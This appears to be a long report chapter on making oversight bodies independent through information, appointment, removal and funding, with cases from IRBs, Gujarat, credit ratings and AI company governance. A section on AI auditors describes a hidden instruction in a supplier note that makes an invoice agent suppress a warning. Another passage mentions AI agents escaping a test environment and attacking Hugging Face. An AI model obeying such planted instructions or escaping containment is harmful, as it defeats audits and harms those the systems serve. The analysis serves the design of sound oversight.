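In the cases of Ellen Roche and Jesse Gelsinger, who both died, a second board with the same files would have had the same gaps in its information. Someone who received the patients' blood results directly from the laboratory might have seen the liver damage in Gelsinger's case in time.

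Incentives can differ even when everybody has the same information. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed part of it to their own supervisors. Adding more supervisors of the same kind would only have added more people taking a share. Higher judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation, and the corrupt members were prosecuted. Hurwicz thought self-interest was enough to explain the officials' behaviour, since the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption.

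A second layer of review needs at least one source of information that the operator and the committee do not control, and a reason to use it. Without that information, the reviewing body will be unable to see faults, however eager it is to find them. Even with the information, it may keep quiet if it has no motive to act.

Two review bodies still cannot be completely independent. In one experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would predict. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, and some dangerous proposals are probably hard to recognize. The 80% second catch rate in the worked example is therefore best treated as an upper limit, even for a well-designed second body.

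### AI systems that audit AI systems

Auditors now use AI agents, systems that plan and use software tools with little supervision, to test an organisation's controls. This creates a new form of correlated failure, because the organisation may also run on AI agents. If both sides use the same underlying model, the audit can add almost nothing while appearing to be a second opinion.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) consider an agent that compares a company's orders, deliveries and invoices and flags mismatches. A supplier writes a note with a hidden instruction that makes the agent suppress a warning. The company's internal audit team checks the invoices with a second agent from the same model family. The instruction that fooled the first agent will tend to fool the second, however diligent the team is.

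One proposal is to grade every audit from 0 to 3 on three scales. "Principal" means whoever controls the auditor, "substrate" means the technical components an AI system depends on, and "evidence" concerns who could have altered the records.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model and tools | The agent's own account |
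| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that anybody can repeat | Records from a protected computing environment that also guards against fabrication at the source |

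The audit's overall grade is its lowest score. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets 3 for principal, but if she runs the audited company's model on the company's account of events, the overall grade is 0. If the auditor or the audited party will not disclose which model it uses, the substrate score cannot exceed 1. AI systems may gather evidence at any grade, but a named human with the authority to withhold the opinion has to sign it.

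Their formula for shared misses also applies to the 1,000 proposals. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of dangerous proposals will both miss 4% if their errors are independent. In the row where the reviewers share a file and blind spots, both miss eight of the 50 dangerous proposals, or 16%, which implies a correlation of 0.75 between their misses. By a rule from survey sampling, those two reviewers are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation would never make the group equivalent to more than 1.33 independent reviewers.

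Using models from different vendors helps less than one might hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was equivalent to only about two independent votes. Those judges were scoring generated text, so the result may not carry over to audits. Still, it is why the top substrate grade requires fixed, repeatable checks on the most important points. For example, a note from the supplier cannot change the result of an ordinary program that compares an invoice with an order.

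In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an internal team that uses the same model family as the company's agent finds and reports 5.9% of the detectable faults that the agent missed. An outside firm that uses the same family but has better evidence finds and reports 8.9% on most types of fault. An internal team with different technology and the strongest evidence gets between 52% and 60%. On these figures, changing the auditor's technology matters much more than changing its employer. But the percentages depend on inputs that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose themselves, and they don't come from any real audit. Those inputs include a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds and an assumption that 90% of the same-model auditor's misses come from common causes.

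The grading scheme has other limits, most of which its creators acknowledge. A 2 for evidence is not obviously as good as a 2 for principal, so taking the lowest score is partly a convention. A high grade also doesn't mean the auditor asked sensible questions. The separate scores are still useful, because an institution that advertises an "independent" audit often means only that it hired another company.

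### Adding a layer or repairing the committee

The best place to start is with dangerous projects the committee is known to have missed. These may have been discovered through accidents, complaints, repeat reviews or planted cases. For each one, the person deciding can ask what it would have taken to catch it.

1. *The committee had the information, or could easily have obtained it.* This calls for repairs, such as more time or a specialist. Johns Hopkins is an example.
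2. *The committee could not have known, or its members had reasons to keep quiet.* A new layer can help if it has its own source of information and does not share those reasons. Pennsylvania is an example.
3. *Nobody knows what the committee misses.* It is too early to choose. A few planted cases or repeat reviews will cost less than a permanent new body, and will show whether it has anything to catch.

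If a new layer still looks promising, the next step is to go through the known misses again and count how many it would have caught with the documents it would actually receive. A body that would catch two in 10 of those misses does no more good than raising the committee's own success rate from 80% to 84%, which better staffing might achieve for less money. The committee would have to reach 96% to match a body that would catch eight in 10, and it is unlikely to do that just by trying harder. The count will be rough, because the known misses may differ from the undiscovered ones.

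Somebody should also keep measuring the committee separately after the new layer starts work. In the worked example, the second body with shared blind spots catches two dangerous proposals a year while the committee is careful and four once the committee has relaxed. The second body's annual report would show twice as many catches, even though the number of dangerous projects going ahead had also doubled, from eight to 16.

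## Appointing and removing reviewers

Members of a second review body need a reason to act on what they learn, and whoever controls their appointments can take that reason away. A reviewer who expects to lose her seat after an unwelcome finding has a motive to keep quiet, even if nobody threatens her.

Many ethics committees have little protection against an official who wants to replace a member for asking unwelcome questions. The Common Rule specifies what kinds of people must sit on an American IRB, but it lets the institution choose them and sets no terms of office or grounds for removal. Unless the institution has adopted stricter rules of its own, the official can appoint someone else the next year.

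### The choices and their costs

Whoever draws up the list of candidates often has more influence than the person who approves it. An operator that nominates its own reviewers can leave out everybody who has criticised it, and a later vote on the list won't add them back. Candidates nominated by a professional society or a court would owe the operator less, but the nominating body may know little about the work or favour people it has ties to.

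Requiring a second party to confirm appointments makes it harder for either side to install an ally. It can also leave seats empty, because either side can block an appointment by doing nothing. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews American counterterrorism programmes, has five members whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. For most of 2017 and 2018 it had too few members for a quorum.

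Long, overlapping terms slow down anyone who wants to take over a board. Suppose a board has five members with five-year terms. If one term ends each year, a new chief executive who fills every vacancy needs between two and three years to appoint a majority. If all five terms end together, she may be able to replace the whole board in her first month. The delay also protects members who have lost touch with the field, and on a public body it can block or delay a policy that voters have just chosen.

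Whether members can be reappointed matters as much as how long they serve. A member who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Limiting members to a single long term removes that reason, but it also means experienced people have to leave, and they may be hard to replace in a field as small as pathogen research.

When board members choose their own successors, the operator cannot pack the board. But members tend to choose people they know and agree with, so a majority that has grown complacent may keep appointing like-minded successors.

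The power to dismiss reviewers at will makes it easy to quickly remove one who never reads the files, but it also means that reviewers risk their jobs with every unwelcome finding. Allowing removal only for cause, meaning for listed reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct, lowers that risk. But it also protects reviewers with poor judgement, which is seldom a listed reason. And the list gives reviewers little protection if the operator decides whether a listed reason applies.

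If a body's members pick their own successors and nobody can remove them, the body answers to nobody. This ends the regress of oversight, but it leaves no way to correct the body if it goes wrong. The fictional O5 Council is in roughly that position.

### Google and Meta

In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal, mainly over her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

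The employees objected to one member's appointment, not to anything the council had found. Google had no separate body that could judge a complaint about a member, so the company itself had to defend her, dismiss her or abolish the council.

Facebook, now Meta, put more distance between itself and its reviewers. Its Oversight Board, whose first members took office in 2020, hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. When Facebook (2019) consulted the public on the design, people worried that the company would have the power to remove members. Facebook gave that power to a trust instead. According to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), the trust has at least three individual trustees and one corporate trustee, and also supervises the Board's administration and budget.

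Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), Meta chose the first co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other original members. For later appointments, a committee of the Board selects candidates and the trustees formally appoint them. Meta and any member of the public may propose candidates. Members serve three-year terms, and after the first terms ended, Meta left selection to the Board.

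The trustees may remove a member early for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. This rule is sensible but imperfect, because someone who wanted to punish a member for her votes could look for a breach of the code. Members' protection therefore depends heavily on the trustees having no stake in the votes.

The Board was still operating in the summer of 2026. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), counted more than 200 decisions and urged AI companies to give their overseers fixed, staggered terms and protection from removal without cause. As members, they have an interest in the reputation of the Board's model. The Board's record is also a fairly easy test of that model, because the decisions that bind Meta concern particular posts, and none could halt a product on which the company's future depended.

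### OpenAI

In November 2023 the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no duty to increase anyone's profits, and nobody disputed their power to dismiss him.

Altman was back in five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, as well as venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman then left the board.

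OpenAI's directors had the authority to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not keep the company running without his supporters, so the board's opponents could prevail without changing any rule. The directors also gave very little public explanation, so outsiders who might have backed them had little information to judge by. WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal.

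OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and Altman was one of its first members. In August, OpenAI (2024) announced the appointment of Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, to its board. Altman left the committee that September, and Kolter became its chair.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. But when the change took effect, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so most of those with the power to remove company directors were company directors themselves.

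Kolter is an exception. Fortune (2025), citing the agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, reported that he sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. His committee kept its existing authority. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined him in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation gave Christiano seats on its board and the committee, and a non-voting place at the company's board meetings.

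These arrangements give the committee two members who do not also run the company. They still depend on the Foundation's board, which fills its own vacancies. The commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware are an outside check, but they could change. One critic told Fortune (2026) in June that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement to help it sell shares to the public.

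### Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, gave an outside trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose directors. The trust holds a special class of shares with no right to profits. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would first elect one of five directors and eventually three. The trust reached a majority in 2026, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the number at four of seven directors after the company's stock market listing that November.

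Anthropic's trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees choose their successors after consulting Anthropic, which announced in January 2026 that they had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026). Yoshino and Lemos criticised the trustees' one-year terms and noted that the agreement governing the trust was not public. Short terms are less dangerous when fellow trustees decide who stays, but such terms still make it easy to drop a trustee quietly.

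NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through the directors it elects. The seven co-founders control the other seats because one special share gives them 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters.

As a side effect, the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. According to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

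Years before the listing, AI Lab Watch objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not fully disclosed. The terms are now clearer. Dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholder votes, so any one co-founder can block this.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that if the trust's directors wanted to delay a powerful model for two months of further tests, the founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trust. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and employees together held about $232 billion. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's general counsel had assured worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at his company. Anthropic's founders and shareholders would not need to threaten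 to leave, as OpenAI's employees did, because they could hold a vote.

Without the override, a handful of trustees who choose one another could control a company worth more than $1 trillion, and nobody could correct them if they used that control foolishly. But the people who hold the override would also gain most from an early release. A court that could dissolve the trust for misconduct would have less to gain, though it would also act more slowly.

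The trustees' expertise matters as well. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks to him like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees might lose an argument about a dangerous model without anyone having to override them. No public dispute has yet shown what they would do.

### American public bodies

Companies can write whatever rules their owners accept. The US government has less freedom, because over the past two decades the Supreme Court has limited how far Congress can protect officials from removal by the president.

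The PCAOB, the board that inspects audit firms, was an early case. Congress had allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission to remove the board's members only for good cause, and everybody in the case assumed that the president could remove the commissioners only for cause too. A president who thought the board was failing therefore could not dismiss its members, or dismiss the commissioners merely for keeping them. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Court ruled by five votes to four that combining the two layers of protection was unconstitutional. The board survived, but the Commission can now remove its members at will. In June 2021, a few months after the presidency changed hands, the Commission removed the chairman and invited applications for all five seats.

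In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. One was the inspector general for the health department, which includes FDA, NIH and the office that oversees IRBs. A president can remove inspectors general for almost any reason but must give Congress 30 days' notice with specific reasons, which Trump did not do. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

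The president removed the PCLOB's three Democratic members the same month. That left one Republican and no quorum, which disabled the board even though the law that created it was still in force. The statute gives members six-year terms but does not expressly protect them from removal. Two of the three sued and won in a district court, but an appeals court suspended the order.

Trump then dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. FTC members serve seven-year terms, and the statute allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told the two Democrats their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

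She lost in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the protection from removal was unconstitutional. They also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that Congress had relied on to create independent commissions. The majority left open whether Congress may still protect offices that exercise no executive power, and whether it may protect the Federal Reserve. In a separate ruling, as the National Constitution Center explains, the Court found that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to contest her dismissal.

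### The argument over the president's control

Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, treated removal as a matter of accountability. He argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected person so that everyone knows whom to blame. He cited James Madison's argument of 1789 that the lowest officers should depend on those above them, the highest on the president, and the president on the community. Freeing an official from the president's control does not give the people control over her, and it may make her more dependent on Congress. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, makes the same case from the perspective of those the agencies regulate. In her view, the old rule produced officials who could make policy, prosecute and judge with no meaningful check on their power.

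Slaughter argued that Congress may reasonably decide that some officials should lose their jobs only for certain causes and after certain procedures. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, defended the commissions as a way to base decisions on nonpartisan expertise and technical knowledge. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), she predicted that the ruling would cause chaos by upsetting the structure of agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Roberts replied that Slaughter's reasonableness test had no real limit, because it would let Congress take most of the Justice Department away from the president.

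Madison's chain of dependence is also an answer to the regress, much like Hurwicz's, which put voters in charge of the last official. It works best for officials who make policy. A voter can reasonably hold a president responsible for what the FTC does about mergers. But she has one vote every four years for an entire administration and can hardly use it to defend one inspector general whose report she never saw.

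Accountability through the president works least well when the president has something to hide. If an inspector general finds misconduct by the president's allies, the finding embarrasses the person who can fire her. On a commission with members from both parties, the minority members have a motive to publicise the majority's mistakes, but that check is lost if the president can and does remove them. This doesn't refute the majority opinion's reading of the Constitution, but it does mean that making reviewers accountable to the president can make them less effective at reviewing his administration.

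The ruling reaches bodies that oversee dangerous technology. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and plainly exercises executive power. A month earlier he had dismissed the vice-chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, whose members also had statutory for-cause protection. Because that board can only make recommendations, its members have a better argument that the Court left their case open. The president can also now expect to control the commissioners, who can remove PCAOB members at will.

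Congress still has another model in the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies on its behalf. The president appoints the head of the office, with Senate confirmation, for a single 15-year term from candidates recommended by a commission of congressional leaders. Only Congress can remove the head, and as a result the office cannot execute the law. It can investigate and publish its findings, but others must act on them.

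### Signs that an appointment rule will fail

The easiest way to test an appointment rule is to imagine that the reviewers have just blocked the operator's most valuable project, and then work out what the operator and its allies could lawfully do in response within a month. Several possible answers should worry anyone assessing the arrangement.

1. *The operator can abolish the body, but cannot easily remove one member.* A quarrel over a single person may then destroy the whole arrangement, as it did at Google.
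2. *The people who can overrule the reviewers would profit from doing so.* It helps to write down what a three-month delay would cost each of them. A requirement that they act unanimously gives some protection, but less if all of them own the same shares.
3. *A few empty seats would stop the body from acting.* The number to look for is how many departures would break the quorum, and who could leave those seats unfilled.
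4. *The only penalty for an improper removal comes too late.* A dismissed reviewer needs a court or arbitrator who can put her back in her seat while the finding still matters. Otherwise the operator may decide that breaking the rule is worth it.
5. *The reviewers and the people they review are mostly the same people.* A list of members' other jobs and board seats will show this faster than a diagram of the organisation.
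6. *The reviewers have a drastic power and no plan for using it.* A board that can dismiss a chief executive should know who would run the company the next morning, what it would tell the staff, and which investors or customers could force it to back down.
7. *The operator can change the appointment rules by itself, or keeps them secret.* Reviewers cannot rely on protection that may disappear after their first serious objection, and outsiders cannot protest about a breach of rules they have never seen.

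## Paying reviewers

A reviewer whom the operator cannot dismiss may still need the operator's money. Audit firms, testing companies and commercial ethics boards are usually hired by the job rather than appointed, and the client decides after each job whether to hire them again.

### Why a paid reviewer leans

A testing firm can have a financial reason to keep quiet about faults even if nobody offers it a bribe. Suppose it makes $200,000 a year from one client and expects to keep that client for another five years. Reporting a serious fault puts $1 million at risk. If the firm keeps quiet, there might be a 2% chance that the fault comes to light and costs it $5 million in fines and lost business. That is an expected loss of only $100,000. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is common, because an annoyed client can leave within months, while the penalty for an unreported fault may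 come years later or never.

Competition can make this worse. If every firm would report the fault, the client gains nothing by switching. But if one rival is lenient, a firm can see that reporting the fault might lose it the client, even if the client makes no threat. Firms may also compete on price, which gives them a reason to cut back on the review or skip it.

Reviewers may have financial ties to the company they review beyond the fee for the review. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees. They expect similar ties in AI, where many qualified assessors used to work for developers. Some may still own shares they cannot yet sell, and others may hope for a job at a company they are assessing.

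Some reviewers will tell the truth anyway. Researchers can rarely find out how many, because they would need to know what an honest review would have found. Factory pollution is an exception, because a second team can measure it again.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

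Audit prices were so low that some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, would have cost around 40,000. Some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The other 233 had a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010:

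1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeats were the back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

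Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at some of the plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect them.

The old system's reports were badly wrong. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for airborne dust, while the back-checks found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. If plants had been running just under the limit to save money, the back-checks would have clustered there too. The auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. They also overstated pollution at some very clean plants, presumably because measuring it would have cost money.

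Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, but 39% of its dust readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were less likely to report that a plant complied when they audited it under the new rules. So the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest firms. Nor did it come from making auditors richer, since a firm could have spent the extra income on better work at all its plants.

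About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. Water pollution was clearly lower, but the difference in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues had evidence that those readings were genuine.

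The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The way the regulator penalised plants probably explains this. When its own inspectors found pollution slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% for readings more than 10 times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where they were likely to lead to a serious penalty.

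### What the Gujarat experiment cannot separate

The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it cannot show which of them made auditors more honest, or whether central payment alone would have helped. The results offer some clues. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but jumped when pay for accuracy began. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately after a recent back-check. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison, so something else could have caused the differences.

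Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can keep the higher fee and still invent them. If plants choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. This reasoning is convincing, but it means that an institution that copies only the central fund should not expect an 80% improvement.

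The experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the people who checked them. The money in the pool was also raised for the study, so plants were not charged a levy that they might have resisted. A second team can check a dust reading by measuring again, but no measurement can show whether an ethics committee was right to accept a risk to patients. Paying a committee for accuracy would require another way to establish the right answer, such as planting faults for it to find.

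### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had a similar arrangement, with much more money at stake. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. According to Scholl in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, when an analyst doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating, AAA, the bank went to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused to give the rating would have immediately lost its share of a booming market. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

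Almost everybody misjudged American house prices, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the agencies' incentives mattered too. In one agency, an internal team that monitored existing ratings judged bundled debt more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business to lose.

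Government approval of the agencies did not prevent any of this. In 2008 New York's attorney general got them to agree that clients would pay for a rating up front, which makes it harder to tie the fee to the result. But a bank unhappy with its rating could still take its next bundle to another agency. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform in any audit market that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

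### Commercial ethics boards

American medical research has moved towards independent IRBs, which charge for their reviews and have no ties to the institution that conducts or sponsors the research. According to GAO, independent boards make up 2% of the country's IRBs, but their share of the drug research in FDA's data rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have exaggerated the last part of this rise by disrupting research at universities and hospitals.

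Private equity firms, which typically buy companies to sell them later at a profit, have bought and merged many of these boards. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, combined 17 boards between them. In 2021 they handled about 92% of the independent boards' share of this research, or roughly 44% of the total.

Most of the experts GAO interviewed saw possible harm in private investment, including less attention to the risks for patients. Three thought that for-profit boards might approve a trial quickly to satisfy a client. A press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), presented some of these opinions as findings. It quotes her as saying that the report found private equity was creating panels "beholden to their clients". GAO attributed this view to some experts, one outside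 organisation and one IRB. It did not show that a change of owner had made any board's decisions worse.

Defenders of commercial boards say the boards are fast because they have more resources. Some meet several times a week, pay their members and employ trained staff, while university boards often depend on unpaid volunteers with other jobs. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards reported taking about three weeks from submission to final approval, and two boards attached to institutions reported about 18 weeks. If most of that difference is time spent waiting for the next meeting, patients lose nothing from a faster review.

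Some of the difference may come from the review itself. Articles that GAO consulted suggest that university boards take longer partly because they try to improve the design of studies, rather than only asking whether the study as written would harm anybody. Skipping the design review is a doubtful way to save time, since an IRB has to find that a trial's design is sound before approving it.

University boards also have conflicts, because the university wants the research money. Four of the institutional boards in GAO's sample do not let people who raise research funds serve as members, and five of the independent boards exclude people who run the business. Federal rules require neither precaution. Commercial boards differ in that a dissatisfied sponsor can take its next trial to a competitor. Only one of the three boards in GAO's undercover test approved the fictitious device, but a sponsor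 can try several boards and needs approval from just one.

The available evidence does not show that commercial boards are worse on the whole than noncommercial ones. To find out, somebody would have to send the same flawed protocols to both kinds. Federal inspectors mainly check whether boards follow procedure, so their findings cannot settle the question.

### Who pays AI evaluators

The best-known outside evaluators of AI try to avoid the problem by refusing developers' money. METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, relies on donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it bars employees of frontier developers from donating. So it took no payment from OpenAI when it investigated how the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

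In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that donors had committed around $71 million in six months. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

AVERI, another nonprofit, audited Google DeepMind for free. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts credits for using six companies' models, including DeepMind's. Developers also give METR significant free access to their models. Credits and free access cannot pay salaries, so they are less tempting than a fee. But an evaluator cannot easily replace them, because only the developer can supply its unreleased models.

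A reviewer funded by donations can still have a conflict of interest if its donors have a stake in the company it reviews. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by a Substack writer, Kevin Bass, that METR ultimately depends on money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose charitable holdings include shares in Anthropic. METR has tested Anthropic's models and reviewed its risk reports. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass names, says the shares did not go to his organisation. METR's website lists neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's other foundation as a donor, though the list is incomplete.

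Even if Bass is right about where the money came from, that would not show that it affected METR's findings. A client that pays for a test can put pressure on the tester by refusing to pay for the next one. A donor's shares would have the same effect only if the donor cut its grants after a critical report, or if METR feared that it might. Donors who give because they worry about AI could also push METR the other way, by rewarding alarming results. METR could address many of these concerns by publishing how much it receives from each large donor and which of those donors own shares in the companies it assesses.

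Other evaluators sell their services to developers, so they have the same problem as the testing firm at the start of this section. Theirs may be worse, because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator with only three clients may not survive losing one. But a business can grow without waiting for donations, and it may be able to pay the salaries needed to hire scarce researchers.

### Should AI developers choose among competing auditors?

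Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wants to build a market of this kind. The government would set outcome-based safety standards and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and developers certified by one of these verifiers would get partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence.

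Freedman argues that this would separate the facts about an AI system from the political decision about what to do with them. Competition would also give each verifier a reason to improve its methods. This is a serious advantage because tests in this field go out of date quickly, and a single official tester might have little reason to replace outdated ones.

Scholl thinks verifiers would instead compete on speed and price. Developers that have to get a certificate will want a quick and cheap one, so a verifier that does more than the government's minimum will lose customers. He doubts that the threat of punishment would help much. The accountants who audited the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. A government with only two or three licensed verifiers would be in the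 same position, since withdrawing one licence could stop much of the industry's work.

The disagreement partly depends on who wants an honest report. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because a fire could kill her. Scholl suspects that some buyers of AI would prefer a developer that spent less on safety and more on features, since much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. If he is right, a reputation for honesty would help verifiers too little. The evidence from Gujarat is mixed. In a separate study, Duflo and colleagues found some signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but that had not stopped widespread false reporting.

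Scholl's further argument, that assigning verifiers at random would destroy the competition Freedman's plan depends on, goes too far. Gujarat's auditors could not compete for plants under the new system, but in the second year they competed for pay by being accurate. A public body could assign AI verifiers and pay more to those who found planted faults or whose results held up when somebody repeated the tests. But there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI system is, so a bonus might reward verifiers for being good at whatever was easiest to check.

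### Other ways to pay

Each source of money gives somebody different the power to punish an unwelcome finding.

| Source of money | Who usually chooses the reviewer | Who could cut the money off |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the operator | The operator | The operator |
| Fixed fee, with the state assigning reviewers | A public agency | The agency or the legislature |
| Pooled payments from the industry | The managers of the fund | The companies, if payment is voluntary |
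| Donations | Reviewer and operator, by agreement | The donors |
| Taxes | A public agency | The legislature |
| Insurance premiums | The insurer | The insurer |

Having the state assign reviewers, as a proposal in California would do for auditors of AI developers, deals most directly with a reviewer's fear of losing a client. It is also the option closest to what worked in Gujarat. But an agency that assigns reviewers can have favourites, and random assignment may send a reviewer to a system she does not understand. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where reviewers, like financial auditors, need time to learn a client's affairs.

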